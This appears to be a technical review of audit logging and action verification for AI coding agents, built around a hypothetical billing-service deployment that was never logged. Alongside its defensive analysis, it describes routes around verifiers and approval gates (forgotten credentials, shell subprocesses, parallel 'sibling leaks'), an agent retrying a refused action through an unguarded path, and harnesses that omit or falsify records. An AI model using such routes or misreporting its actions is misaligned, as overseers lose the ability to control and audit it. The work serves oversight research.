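The test environment kept its own ledger at two places that the harness could not avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and another program logged the processes the harness started and the files it changed. Two automatic checks then compared the ledger with the harness's record, piece by piece. Text in the ledger but not in the record indicated an omission, and text in the record but not in the ledger indicated a fabrication or a rewrite. The checks found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, and reported nothing on 28 ordinary aider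 runs.

The hash chain's score of zero was certain in advance, because the chain hashed whatever the harness wrote. It demonstrates the corollary and is not a measurement of how often hash chains fail. The ledger's perfect score also comes from an easy test: the researchers had planted the falsehoods themselves, used only one harness, and chose one that works in a single turn. Their later tests give a better idea of how well the method works:

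| Test | Omissions found | All alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with a second vendor's model | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exceptions named beforehand |
| Three harnesses with a third vendor's model, all rules fixed before the runs | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model, such as the output of the last tool call. Because the researchers added some exceptions after reading the records in the first test, the second test measures false alarms more reliably. In the second test, the checks correctly reported missing content in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent.

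Reading the records carefully was a poor substitute for checking the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether aider's records were faithful accounts. The models answered "unfaithful" for 7 and 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply, and for 5 of 13 and 11 of 14 honest records. Neither could tell an omission from an honest record. Both did better with the fabricated paragraph, which gave them text to question.

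The ledger can also miss a falsehood. If the harness shows the model a false test result and records the same result, the record matches what the model saw. The researchers built this case in 14 runs, 11 of which had a failing result to falsify. In those 11, the ledger exposed the falsehood only because it had separately logged the test process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. An exit code is little evidence of what a remote service did. For the billing service, such a ledger could show that a deployment command ran and finished without an error, but confirming which build customers received would require the hosting platform's records.

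The method also assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model without going through the proxy, and that whoever runs the test environment is honest. In the original 28 runs, the harness had access details that would have let it add rows to the ledger, but it never used them. The researchers repeated the test with separate database accounts and a network whose only exit was the proxy, and got the same counts. They also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the three-harness test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An operator who rewrote the ledger could not have changed those copies. But the ledger could expose an omitted reply only because every reply had to pass through the proxy.

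### Missing entries and thin entries

A log can also mention an action and still say too little about it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measure the two faults separately. Their Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions about which the log preserves at least one field:

ACR = actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Record Fidelity (RF) describes the quality of those entries. For each logged action, an auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct its outside effect and calculates the fraction that the log preserves. RF is the average of these fractions over the actions that have an entry.

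Suppose the coding agent deploys five times in a week, and reconstructing each deployment requires four fields: the tool, the build number, the environment (test or production) and the platform's reply.

| Build | Fields in the log | Fraction preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 211 | All four | 1 |
| 212 | Tool and build number | 0.5 |
| 213 | Tool only | 0.25 |
| 214 | All four | 1 |
| 215 | No entry | Not included in RF |

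The coverage rate is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Record fidelity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. If the recorder had also dropped the entry for build 213, fidelity would have risen to 0.83 while coverage fell to 0.6. A firm that reports only fidelity can therefore improve its score by discarding its worst entries.

The entry for build 213 shows that the agent called the deployment tool, so the auditor can ask the hosting platform for the rest, but nothing in the log would lead the auditor to ask about build 215. Sealing the log helps with neither fault. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a separate scale, from no protection to signed entries, and every entry in the table could have the top grade. They also point out that later analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace in the record.

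One missing field can make a whole class of questions impossible to answer from the log. If no entry records who approved a deployment, an auditor cannot decide from the log whether the firm followed its approval policy, even if the log contains every deployment of the year. Nian and colleagues prove this for any rule that a program can check against named fields. The remedy is to work out from the policies which fields the log must contain.

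The coverage rate is harder to obtain in practice than the example suggests, because its denominator is the number of actions that really happened, which an auditor cannot get from the log alone. An auditor who counted only the deployments in this log would find four and calculate a perfect score of 1, and would need another source to discover the fifth. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured these quantities in a complete audit of a deployed system, and they give no guidance on what score would be good enough.

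### Evidence from outside the log

The services an agent uses often keep their own records, and the two-worlds argument does not apply to an auditor who can read those records. In the second version of the afternoon, the hosting platform's deployment history would list build 215.

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (whether recorded events happened) from completeness (whether the firm recorded everything that happened), and they test completeness by tracing outside confirmations into the firm's books. Zhao recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions. For example, a deployment that appears only in the platform's history points to an omission from the log, while one that appears only in the log points to a false entry or a request that never took effect.

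A mismatch between an agent's log and another record can have several causes. In another part of Zhao's constructed case, the document agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would rule out the last explanation in advance. Including the same identifier for each action in both records would make them easier to compare.

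Service records are usually private, so an auditor may have trouble getting them. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service issue a signed receipt for every call it receives. In the protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service performs or refuses the action, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public transparency log. The owner finds the receipts by searching the log for a hash of the token. A receipt is less than half a kilobyte, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop with a simulated log.

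Neither the agent nor its operator holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt or alter one unnoticed. If the hosting platform issued receipts, the one for build 215 would expose the gap in the firm's log. Sello mainly protects an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's computers. But the billing firm both owns and runs its agent, so a customer's auditor would still need the firm's help to decrypt the receipts.

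An empty search result tells the owner much less, because several different situations produce it:

- The agent did nothing.
- It acted through services that do not issue receipts.
- It used a different token, so its receipts are filed under a different hash.
- The service performed the action but failed to publish the receipt.
- The operator of the transparency log, or of its search index, left the receipt out of the results.
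- The owner searched the wrong log.

Figuera acknowledges this ambiguity. Sello can prove that a receipt is in the log, but not that the search returned every matching receipt. An owner could download and search the whole log, use several independent logs, or require the log's operator to sign a statement that the results are complete. These measures help when a receipt exists but doesn't reach the owner, not when the service never issued one, and Figuera puts adoption by services in 2026 at zero. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can also sign a false receipt.

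Sequence numbers can show that an entry is missing, as when a log jumps from entry 40 to entry 42. But the recorder assigns a number only when an event arrives, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* numbers its events and still excludes completeness from its goals. Numbers are more useful when another party assigns them. If the hosting platform numbers its deployments and the firm's log contains 17, 18 and 20, the auditor knows to ask about 19. The approval controller could number its approvals too, but build 215 would have left no gap in them because nobody asked for approval.

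Heartbeats are messages that a system sends at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. Figuera sketches a version in which the token names certain services that must issue a receipt every few seconds during a session. If the receipts stop for ten minutes, the owner has a definite period to investigate, whereas with ordinary receipts the owner would see only that none had arrived. Nobody has built this extension, and the agent's operator might be able to block the heartbeats along with everything else, so Figuera suggests also sending them directly to the owner. A network fault may also cause a missing heartbeat. An unbroken series shows that the channel was working but does not rule out a deployment through another channel.

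### What the EU AI Act and the IETF drafts require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The clause requires the capability to record events, but it does not require tamper evidence or provide a test for whether every action has an entry. Article 26 adds a six-month retention duty for organisations that deploy high-risk systems, which applies to entries that already exist.

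The duties in Article 12 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An amending regulation of July 2026 set both dates, so documents written earlier that year may still give August 2026. A coding agent is not automatically high-risk, so the billing firm may have no duty under Article 12.

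Technical standards could require more than the Act does. In late September 2026, a European standard on logging for AI systems, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval, and an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Zhao could not obtain either text, so it is unclear whether they will require logs to be complete and how an auditor would test that.

Several 2026 drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, deal with records of agent actions. One of them, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a common log format with a mandatory SHA-256 hash chain. Signatures are optional, and the agent makes them with its own key. To verify a session, a program recomputes the digests, checks any signatures, and confirms that the timestamps never run backwards and that each record identifies the one before it. These steps only compare the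 agent's records with each other, so both versions of the afternoon would pass. The draft also requires only a hash of the parameters sent to a tool. An auditor could use it to confirm that a build number matches, but would need to get the number itself from another source. The first version of the draft expired on 29 September 2026. It was an individual submission, without the backing of an IETF working group.

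A separate IETF working group draft, known as AIMS, describes how agents obtain authorization. According to Zhao, it requires tamper-evident audit records, which are meant to let a reader reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. But its minimum fields include the requested action without the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could cover every action and still have low fidelity. Figuera reviews two further drafts that define signed receipts for agent actions, but the signer is a proxy or gateway that the agent's operator may control. None of these drafts creates a legal duty, even where it uses the word "must".

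Both log drafts thus explicitly require integrity, while completeness is at most an aim. Zhao proposes that future guidance require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The second record should hold only the fields needed for the comparison, because a full copy of an agent's actions creates its own privacy problem. For the billing service, the hosting platform is the obvious second writer, and a monthly comparison with its history would have revealed build 215. That comparison would miss a customer file that the agent copied from the workspace to an outside server, because the hosting platform would have no record of the transfer.

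## What follows if every action passes through the trusted verifier

Comparing a log with another party's records works only where such records exist. A firm can instead build its system so that no action takes effect without leaving an entry. Zhao says that supporting a claim about every action would take something like a gateway that no action can bypass. The two-worlds argument does not apply to a log kept this way.

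The resulting guarantee is conditional. Take as its scope every change, during October, to the version of the billing service that runs in production. Suppose that:

- No change in the scope can happen unless the trusted verifier has allowed it and the executor carries it out.
- The executor makes a change only after the recorder has sealed an entry that describes it.
- The verifier, the executor and the recorder follow their rules, and nobody else has their keys.
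- Nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same digest.
- The auditor has the log's current head digest, so nobody can cut off its end unnoticed.

If the log then passes the auditor's checks, every change in the scope has an entry, and the verifier allowed it before it took effect. In symbols, for a scope S and a log T:

for every effect *m* in S, there is an entry *e* in T such that *e* describes *m*, the verifier allowed *e*, and seal(*e*) < commit(*m*)

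Here seal(*e*) is the moment the recorder seals the entry, and commit(*m*) is the moment the change takes effect. If any condition fails, the log can pass every check even though the conclusion is false.

### Declaring the scope

The firm has to define the scope by effects rather than tools. If the scope is "all calls to the deployment tool", a shell command that replaces the running version falls outside it. The guarantee would still be true, but customers could be using a build that nobody approved. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions at a gate, lists routes that a firm can easily forget: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's programming interface, shell subprocesses and background workers. Its research version does not yet close these routes to a hostile program that holds the access token.

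*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) applies the same requirement to routes grouped by their effects. A class of actions qualifies for a no-bypass claim only if every reachable path with an equivalent effect goes through an authorization check. An audit of the system found 11 bypasses, and each one removed the affected path from the claim. In the end, 110 of 250 obligations relied on such a check. For the other 140, the system isolated an action's effects until it had validated them.

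If a firm removes a path that bypasses the verifier from a guarantee's scope, the guarantee stays true but doesn't cover what the agent can reach through that path. Customers should therefore read the scope first. For the billing service, the October scope leaves out files that the agent copies to an outside server. To cover them, the firm would have to add data transfers to the scope and send every transfer through the verifier.

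### A contract, an event stream and a replay context

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang formalize the conditional guarantee with definitions and a theorem, and implement it in a prototype. They call the trusted verifier the Gateway and the executor the Effector. An execution in their model has three parts, written (C, T, R).

C is a contract that fixes in advance who is acting, which capabilities they have, which version of the policy applies and when the permission starts and ends. A contract for the coding agent might allow it to deploy the billing service between 9:00 and 17:00 on one day. The contract's hash serves as its name. A registry stores the contracts, and a separate log lists those the firm has revoked. Revocation is not retroactive, so revoking the contract at 15:00 leaves a deployment from 14:00 valid.

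T, the event stream, is the tamper-evident log of the execution. Each event has 18 fields, including the contract's hash, the verifier's decision that allowed the event, the kind of effect, the resource it changed, the hash of the previous event and a signature. Each event also lists its parent events, so the events form a graph that can show the agent testing two builds at once. Two effects on the same resource must have a definite order, because the auditor needs to know whether build 214 replaced build 213 or the reverse.

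R, the replay context, holds what an auditor needs to rerun the execution: the model and policy versions, the tool definitions, the random seeds and copies of outside inputs such as test output. During a replay, the program reads these copies instead of contacting live services. A successful replay therefore shows that the record is consistent with itself, but the hosting platform might answer differently today.

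### Five checks and the properties they stand for

The auditor runs a program that first confirms the records are well formed, for example that no event is its own ancestor. It then checks five conditions, which Rhodes and Kang call invariants. Each corresponds to a property the firm wants its real system to have.

| Invariant the program checks | Property of the real system |
|---|---|
| I₁: One signed "allow" event starts the execution under a current, unrevoked contract, and every effect descends from it | G₁: No action had an effect without valid authorization |
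| I₂: Every effect points to one earlier, signed "allow" decision whose scope covers it | G₂: Every action stayed within the scope the verifier authorized |
| I₃: No event that descends from a "deny" decision has an effect | G₃: Refused actions changed nothing |
| I₄: Every event contains the previous event's hash and a valid recorder signature, in increasing order | G₄: The record is an unaltered account of what occurred |
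| I₅ₐ: Every event's hash of its replay data matches the data in R | G₅: A replay gives the same result and the same changes |

The left column describes records, while the right describes the world. Suppose the verifier refuses build 215 and the event stream shows nothing further on that branch, so I₃ holds. If somebody then deploys build 215 by another route, G₃ is false, but the program reads the same stream and still accepts it. Rhodes and Kang count this as a failure to record an effect, not as an exception to I₃.

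The paper also shows that none of the five checks is redundant. For each of the first four, it describes a system that passes all the other checks but lacks the property corresponding to that one. In the example for the fifth, a step reads an undeclared input. I₅ₐ passes because it covers only declared inputs, but a replay gives a different result.

When every check passes, the trusted verifier can sign a certificate that contains the contract's name, the root of the event stream and a hash of the replay context. A customer who accepts the certificate in place of the log also accepts the same conditions, including that the verifier itself is sound.

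### Seven assumptions

The link from the left column to the right depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the billing service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody can forge signatures | A weakness in the signature scheme |
| A2 | Nobody can find hash collisions | A weakness in the hash function |
| A3 | One authoritative verifier decision exists for each branch with an effect, and the verifier's signing key is safe | An intruder copies the key |
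| A4 | The recorder's signing key is safe, and its sequence numbers and times never run backwards | An administrator signs invented events |
| A5 | Every effect in the scope has an event that the recorder sealed first | Somebody deploys with a forgotten credential |
| A6 | Every step declares everything it depends on | The agent reads a setting from a server that nobody listed |
| A7 | The recorder's clock never runs backwards within a trace | A technician resets the clock |

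A1 and A2 are cryptographic assumptions. Cryptographers can study them once for everybody, and a firm that uses standard algorithms correctly can rely on the result. Rhodes and Kang call A5 to A7 deployment assumptions, because whether they hold depends on how a particular firm manages its credentials, software and clocks.

A3 and A4 mix the two kinds of assumption. The mathematics of signatures does not keep a key secret, so they also depend on the firm's operations. But the theorem has terms for failures of A5, A6 and A7 and none for a stolen signing key, so it applies only to systems in which A3 and A4 hold.

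### The soundness bound

To say how much protection the checks give, Rhodes and Kang define a game. The attacker may ask the verifier for decisions, have the recorder seal events, and register or revoke contracts. It wins if it produces a contract, an event stream and a replay context that the auditor's program accepts although at least one of G₁ to G₅ is false. Their theorem limits its chance of winning:

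Pr[win] ≤ *q*ᵥ·*F*ᵥ + *q*ᵣ·*F*ᵣ + *q*ₕ²·*K* + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

*F*ᵥ and *F*ᵣ are the chances that an attacker forges a signature of the verifier and of the recorder, and *K* is the chance that the attacker finds a hash collision. The factors *q*ᵥ, *q*ᵣ and *q*ₕ count the verifier's decisions, the recorder's decisions and the hashes. They are included because more decisions and hashes give the attacker more targets. The last three terms are the chances that the system fails to record an effect (trace completeness, A5), that a step has an undeclared dependency (A6) and that the recorder's clock runs backwards (A7).

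The proof goes through the ways the program could accept a false record. Suppose, for example, that a refused action had an effect. If the event stream shows the effect, I₃ fails and the program rejects the stream. If it doesn't, either the effect never entered the stream or somebody altered the stream afterwards by forging a signature or finding a collision. Every other case also ends in at least one failure from the list, so the attacker's chance of winning cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of those failures. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this last step is elementary and that the substance is in the choice of assumptions.

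Suppose the three cryptographic terms add up to 10⁻²⁰, the firm estimates a 1% chance of an unrecorded deployment, and the other two terms are zero. The bound is then almost exactly 1%. Better signatures and longer hashes might reduce the cryptographic total to 10⁻⁴⁰ without noticeably changing the bound.

Cryptography cannot reduce the deployment terms because in each case it works correctly on the wrong material:

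- When somebody deploys build 215 with a forgotten credential, no event exists for the recorder to sign or hash.
- When the agent reads an undeclared setting, the hash in the event correctly covers all the declared inputs. The setting is not among them, and nothing in the event stream indicates that it should be.
- When a technician sets the recorder's clock back from 17:10 to 16:50, the recorder puts a valid signature on a time at which the expired contract still appears to be in force.

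A clock that runs an hour slow satisfies A7 as long as it never goes backwards. The hours in a contract are therefore hours on the recorder's clock, and somebody has to keep that clock accurate. Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three terms and rely on operational controls to keep them small, so a firm that quotes the theorem still needs to give its customers an estimate of each.

### Why every effect has an entry

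Trace completeness is the strongest of the deployment assumptions, and Rhodes and Kang derive it from more concrete conditions. Their Lemma 1 has four:

1. Only the executor's credentials can commit a lasting change within the scope.
2. Before each such change, the executor must send an event to the recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can commit a lasting change within the scope.
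4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

The lemma's conclusion is that every lasting change within the scope has an event that the recorder sealed before the change. The proof starts with an arbitrary change of this kind, such as the switch to build 214.

- Somebody must have used a credential that can make this change. By conditions 1 and 3 it was the executor's, so the executor made the change.
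- By condition 2, the executor had already received a sealed acknowledgement when it made the change.
- By condition 4, only the recorder could have produced that acknowledgement, so the recorder had already sealed the event.

The argument uses no fact that is special to build 214, so it applies to every change in the scope.

The first step treats any change made with the executor's credentials as a change made by the executor. This is valid only if no other program has a copy of those credentials, a requirement the conditions don't spell out.

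The lemma proves that an entry exists, but not that anyone approved the action. To check for approval, the auditor needs I₂, which rejects any recorded effect without a matching "allow" decision. Together, the lemma and I₂ ensure that every change appears in the event stream and that every change in an accepted stream has an approval.

A log entry can also be false. If a faulty executor deploys build 215 but reports build 214, the log has the right number of entries, but one of them is wrong. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) considers this problem for agents at Meta whose executor runs code that a language model has just written. That code could modify the executor to misreport everything it does afterwards. *LogAct* keeps the voters that approve actions on separate infrastructure, out of the executor's reach. The log of approved actions therefore remains sound, and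 an auditor can compare it with the real environment to detect the executor's false reports.

### What a leaked credential does to the proof

Build 215 went live because somebody had left a deployment credential in the workspace. If it was a separate credential, condition 3 of the lemma fails. If it was a copy of the executor's credential, the executor did not have exclusive possession, which the first step of the proof requires. In both cases that step fails, because the auditor cannot infer from a change in production that the executor made it.

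The rest of the system may be working, with the recorder's key safe and the executor still waiting for an acknowledgement before each of its own deployments. This doesn't help with build 215, because neither the recorder nor the executor took part in deploying it. Rhodes and Kang count a leaked credential towards ε_tc in the soundness bound.

The leak also weakens what the auditor can conclude about all the other days on which the credential worked. Entries for deployments that went through the executor are as reliable as before, but the absence of an entry no longer shows that nothing was deployed. Revoking the credential restores the lemma only for later changes. For earlier ones, the auditor needs outside evidence, such as the hosting platform's history.

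Other designs depend on the same condition under different names. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control layer for agents that manage cloud infrastructure and calls the condition "closed execution". Only the control layer holds credentials that can change the infrastructure, and the paper states that its guarantees do not cover systems with any other way of making changes.

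Balakrishnan and colleagues examine whether it is realistic to assume that every action passes through the trusted verifier, which they call the exclusivity assumption. They also give a weaker version because, in production, people, other services and scheduled jobs change the same environment as the agent. In this version, the log has to account faithfully only for the agent's own actions. A firm whose engineers sometimes deploy by hand could adopt it by declaring that the log covers only the agent's deployments. Its auditor would then need a reliable way to tell whether the agent or an engineer made a given deployment.

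### Entries for actions that never finished

Sealing each entry before its action runs ensures that every effect is logged, but some entries will describe actions that never happened. Suppose the recorder seals "deploy build 214", but the host loses power before the executor's command reaches the hosting platform, or the platform refuses the command. The log then contains a valid, approved entry for a deployment that never took place. An auditor should treat such an entry as evidence of permission and intent, and look for another entry that records the result.

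The log may lack a result entry for an action that succeeded. *L3M* (2026), an agent harness built around an append-only log, stores its records before anything they authorize leaves the process. Performing an action and recording its result are still separate operations, so a crash between them can leave the log without the call's outcome. Someone then has to check with the outside service whether the call succeeded, or repeat the call in a form that is safe to repeat.

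Crewroom, the desktop harness Joshi built and describes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), logs every call with side effects before the tool starts. After a crash, it marks any call that has no result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". It gives the same label to calls that never started, which Joshi lists as a fault because "not run" would be more accurate.

A result entry can also be false. In one mode of Crewroom, Joshi used the keyboard to interrupt a 30-second command, and the harness immediately recorded that it had aborted the command before completion. The command kept running and finished its side effect in all three trials. If the command had been deploying build 214, an auditor relying on that entry would believe the build never went live when customers were already using it.

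Databases have long written changes to a log before making them, a technique called write-ahead logging. After a crash, the database reads the log and either completes each interrupted change or undoes it. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that agents cannot simply copy this, because an agent's action can be any piece of code and nobody has defined how to undo it. In LogAct, a restarted executor therefore records the restart in the log instead of repeating its last action. The model then proposes steps to inspect and repair the environment, which need approval like any others.

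Writing the entry after the action risks the opposite error. OpenKedge, the prototype by He and Yu, adds to its ledger when an action is complete. If the system crashes after the platform has switched to build 214 but before the ledger has the entry, the log omits a deployment that happened. Sealing the entry before acting is better for an audit, because an auditor who finds an entry with no result at least knows what to ask the hosting platform.

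A "sealed" record can still be lost. Crewroom counts a record as written once it has handed the record to the operating system, which may not yet have moved the data to disk. The record survives a crash of the harness but not necessarily a power cut. An executor that acts once Crewroom acknowledges the record could therefore deploy a build whose log entry is then lost. Forcing each record to disk before acknowledging it avoids this but takes longer.

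Recording each action before it runs also means that the agent can't act when the recorder is unavailable. Muruaga (2026) accepts this limitation in *Bounded Agents*, where the system refuses an action if it can't reach the evidence store. Muruaga concludes that the audit trail is complete if the gateway handles every call and nobody can compromise the store. This conclusion holds only if the gateway also commits each entry before the action runs, as the architecture prescribes. The formal condition tests only whether the store is reachable, and the store can fail between the test and the write.

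With this rule, an outage of the recorder would also block an urgent repair to the billing service. A firm may want to keep an emergency credential for such cases, but a credential that works without the recorder violates the conditions of Lemma 1 even if nobody ever uses it.

### What the tests measured

Rhodes and Kang built a prototype that runs on one desktop computer and tested two classes of attack on its event streams. In the first, the executor wrote directly, without a decision from the verifier. The second replaced the contents of events, changed their order or deleted them. In 10,000 trials of each class, the auditor's program rejected every attacked stream and none of the unmodified ones.

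The paper cautions that the program rejects these streams by construction, because altered events break the hash links that I₄ checks and direct writes lack the "allow" decision that I₂ requires. The results confirm that the software implements the checks, but the paper does not present these results as evidence of security against an attacker who can forge signatures or seals.

The program also reads only the contract, the event stream and the replay context, so it could catch a direct write only because the write had left an event in the stream. It would miss any effect, such as a deployment, that left no event there. Rhodes and Kang list credential escape as a separate threat but did not include it among the attacks they injected. No misses in 10,000 independent trials would ordinarily imply a miss rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to further attacks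 of the same two kinds.

The checks were fast. The prototype took these times, averaged over 1,000 trials:

| Workload | Without the checks | With the checks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 2.7 ms (66%) |
| Pipeline of five steps | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 2.5 ms (14%) |
| Fifty actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 2.7 ms (4%) |

For a single action, the verifier's decision took 1.1 ms and sealing took 0.8 ms. The 4% increase for the parallel workload is only a rough figure, because it is smaller than the uncertainty of about 4 ms on each measurement. A verifier with a longer policy, or a recorder on another machine, would probably take longer.

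He and Yu report a replay test with a similar limit. They sent OpenKedge 10,000 simulated requests, 7,500 harmless and 2,500 unsafe. The control layer blocked all the unsafe requests and executed the rest. A script then reconstructed all 7,500 executed actions from the ledger, and every reconstruction matched.

The script took its list of actions from the ledger, so an action missing from the ledger would not have been replayed and could not have lowered the score. The total of 7,500 equals the number of harmless requests, which suggests that the ledger lost none of the requests that went through the control layer. The benchmark included no actions that bypassed the control layer. To test for those, the researchers would have needed a record of events from outside the ledger, like the one Dai and colleagues kept outside their harnesses.

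### A thousand changes, three of them unrecorded

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes within the billing service's scope in a year, 997 through the trusted verifier and three with a forgotten credential. The log has 997 entries and passes every check.

Let *m* be the share of changes that pass through the verifier. Let *d*ₘ be the chance that an auditor detects a forbidden change that passed through it, and *d*ᵤ the chance of detecting one that did not. If forbidden changes take the same routes as all other changes, in the same proportions, the chance of detecting one is

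P = *m*·*d*ₘ + (1 − *m*)·*d*ᵤ

If the auditor checks the entries perfectly (*d*ₘ = 1) and reads nothing except the log (*d*ᵤ = 0), then P = 0.997 × 1 + 0.003 × 0, or 99.7%.

This figure is only as good as the assumption about routes. Most of the 997 changes were routine deployments with no reason to go anywhere else. To drop the assumption, let *r* be the chance that a forbidden change avoids the verifier:

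P = (1 − *r*)·*d*ₘ + *r*·*d*ᵤ

| Route of the forbidden change | *r* | Chance of detection from the log |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all changes | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| Either route with equal chance | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always with the forgotten credential | 1 | 0% |

An agent that can choose its route can put itself in the last row, where the result does not depend on the average mediation rate. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the verifier refuses a deployment and the agent keeps trying other ways to finish its task, the refused changes are the ones most likely to go through the unguarded route. Sending another 10,000 routine deployments through the verifier would raise the mediation rate to about 99.97% but leave the last row at zero. Revoking the forgotten credential would close the unguarded route.

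The rate is also a poor guide to whether every change has an entry, since a single missing entry makes that claim false. If each of 1,000 changes independently had a 0.3% chance of going unrecorded, the chance that all of them were recorded would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A system that misses only three changes in a thousand can therefore have an ε_tc of about 95% for the year.

Outside evidence raises *d*ᵤ. If the auditor picks 100 changes at random from the hosting platform's list of 1,000 and looks each one up in the log, the chance of finding at least one of the three unrecorded changes is about 27%. Checking the whole list against the log would find all three. Picking the 100 changes from the log instead would find none, since all 997 entries there are valid.

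An operator can also look for routes around the verifier before anything goes wrong. *ZeroGate* recommends calling the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gate and checking that no other worker can carry out the protected operation. For the billing service, the operator would shut down the trusted verifier and confirm that deployments stop. If one still goes through, the guarantee does not hold for that scope, whatever share of the year's deployments passed through the verifier.

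## Where the verifier can be placed and what passes it by

Lemma 1 guarantees a log entry for every deployment only if nothing except the executor can deploy. Whether a real system meets this condition depends largely on where its trusted verifier is placed. Developers can build the verifier into the harness, close to the model, or place it further out, around the credentials, the network connection or the whole machine. The table lists the main placements, roughly from easiest to hardest to bypass.

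| Placement | What it observes when the agent deploys build 214 | What can pass it by |
|---|---|---|
| Callback in the harness | The tool call and its arguments | Code that reaches the tool without the callback |
| Framework's approval gate | The step that asks for approval | Other steps that run at the same time |
| Proxy for tool calls | The call, its arguments and its result | Programs that the tool starts |
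| Credential broker | The requested change to production | Changes made with another credential, and effects that need none |
| Restricted network route | Each connection and its destination | Effects that do not use the network, and misuse of permitted destinations |
| System-call mediation | Each file, network and process operation | Harm that no single operation reveals |
| Input-output boundary | Each file change and request that leaves an isolated machine | Any channel that the design leaves out |

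The order is approximate, because the placements cover different effects. A broker can stop an unapproved deployment, but it cannot stop the agent from copying a customer file to an outside server, because copying doesn't require a deployment credential. Some systems therefore combine several placements.

### A callback inside the harness

Many harnesses let developers register a callback, a function that the harness runs before each tool call. The callback receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can block a request to deploy build 214 until someone approves it. A callback that only applies fixed rules adds almost no time.

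The check works only if the harness runs the callback on every path that leads to a tool. A retry function or a plug-in that calls the deployment tool directly will skip it, and a new release of the harness can add such a path without anyone noticing. *Kairos* points out that developers have to re-establish this kind of guarantee after every update, and that the approach excludes closed-source agents because outsiders cannot modify their harnesses. The callback also does not protect against a compromised harness, which can skip the check and still record that it ran.

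### An approval gate that pauses one branch

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, often include an approval gate that pauses the agent until a person answers. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether such a pause keeps the agent's actions from taking effect.

Each test was a very small program that used ordinary functions instead of a language model to stand in for the agent's steps. Each function wrote a line to a log at the moment its effect would occur. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, so every test had a yes-or-no result. The tests covered six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI has no gate to test because it collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run. The other five all failed in the same way.

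Suppose the agent asks to deploy build 214 and, in the same step, calls a tool that emails customers about the new version. The framework runs the two calls in parallel. Its gate pauses the branch that needs approval, but the email goes out while the engineer is reading the request. If she refuses the deployment, customers have already received an email about a version they won't get. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

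The other tests found failures that varied more between frameworks:

- **Resuming:** After an approval, both versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from its beginning, so an effect that came before the request happens twice. The three other frameworks with a gate keep completed work and do not repeat it.
- **Cancelling:** In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool completed its effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.
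- **Timing out:** In three frameworks, an effect occurred after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the effect had happened. The OpenAI SDK refuses to put a timeout on a tool that it cannot interrupt, which avoids the problem.

Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph. The pause did not stop any of the 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the gate, but it held back all 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps and all 363 effects that came after the gate on its own branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the leak by placing every sensitive action behind the gate, but this is harder in a framework where the model chooses which calls to send together.

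Khan leaves open whether the leak is a bug or a design choice. The frameworks do not formally promise that a pause stops everything, although their documentation gives that impression. Switching to Temporal, a more robust workflow engine that saves the results of completed steps, does not solve the problem. Temporal did not repeat effects after a restart, but a parallel effect still ran while it waited for approval.

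### How often real models trigger the leak

Khan next ran each of four models 100 times on each of three tasks and passed their plans to LangGraph. Khan counted a plan as risky if the model requested a consequential action together with at least one harmless call. For each risky plan, the test program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

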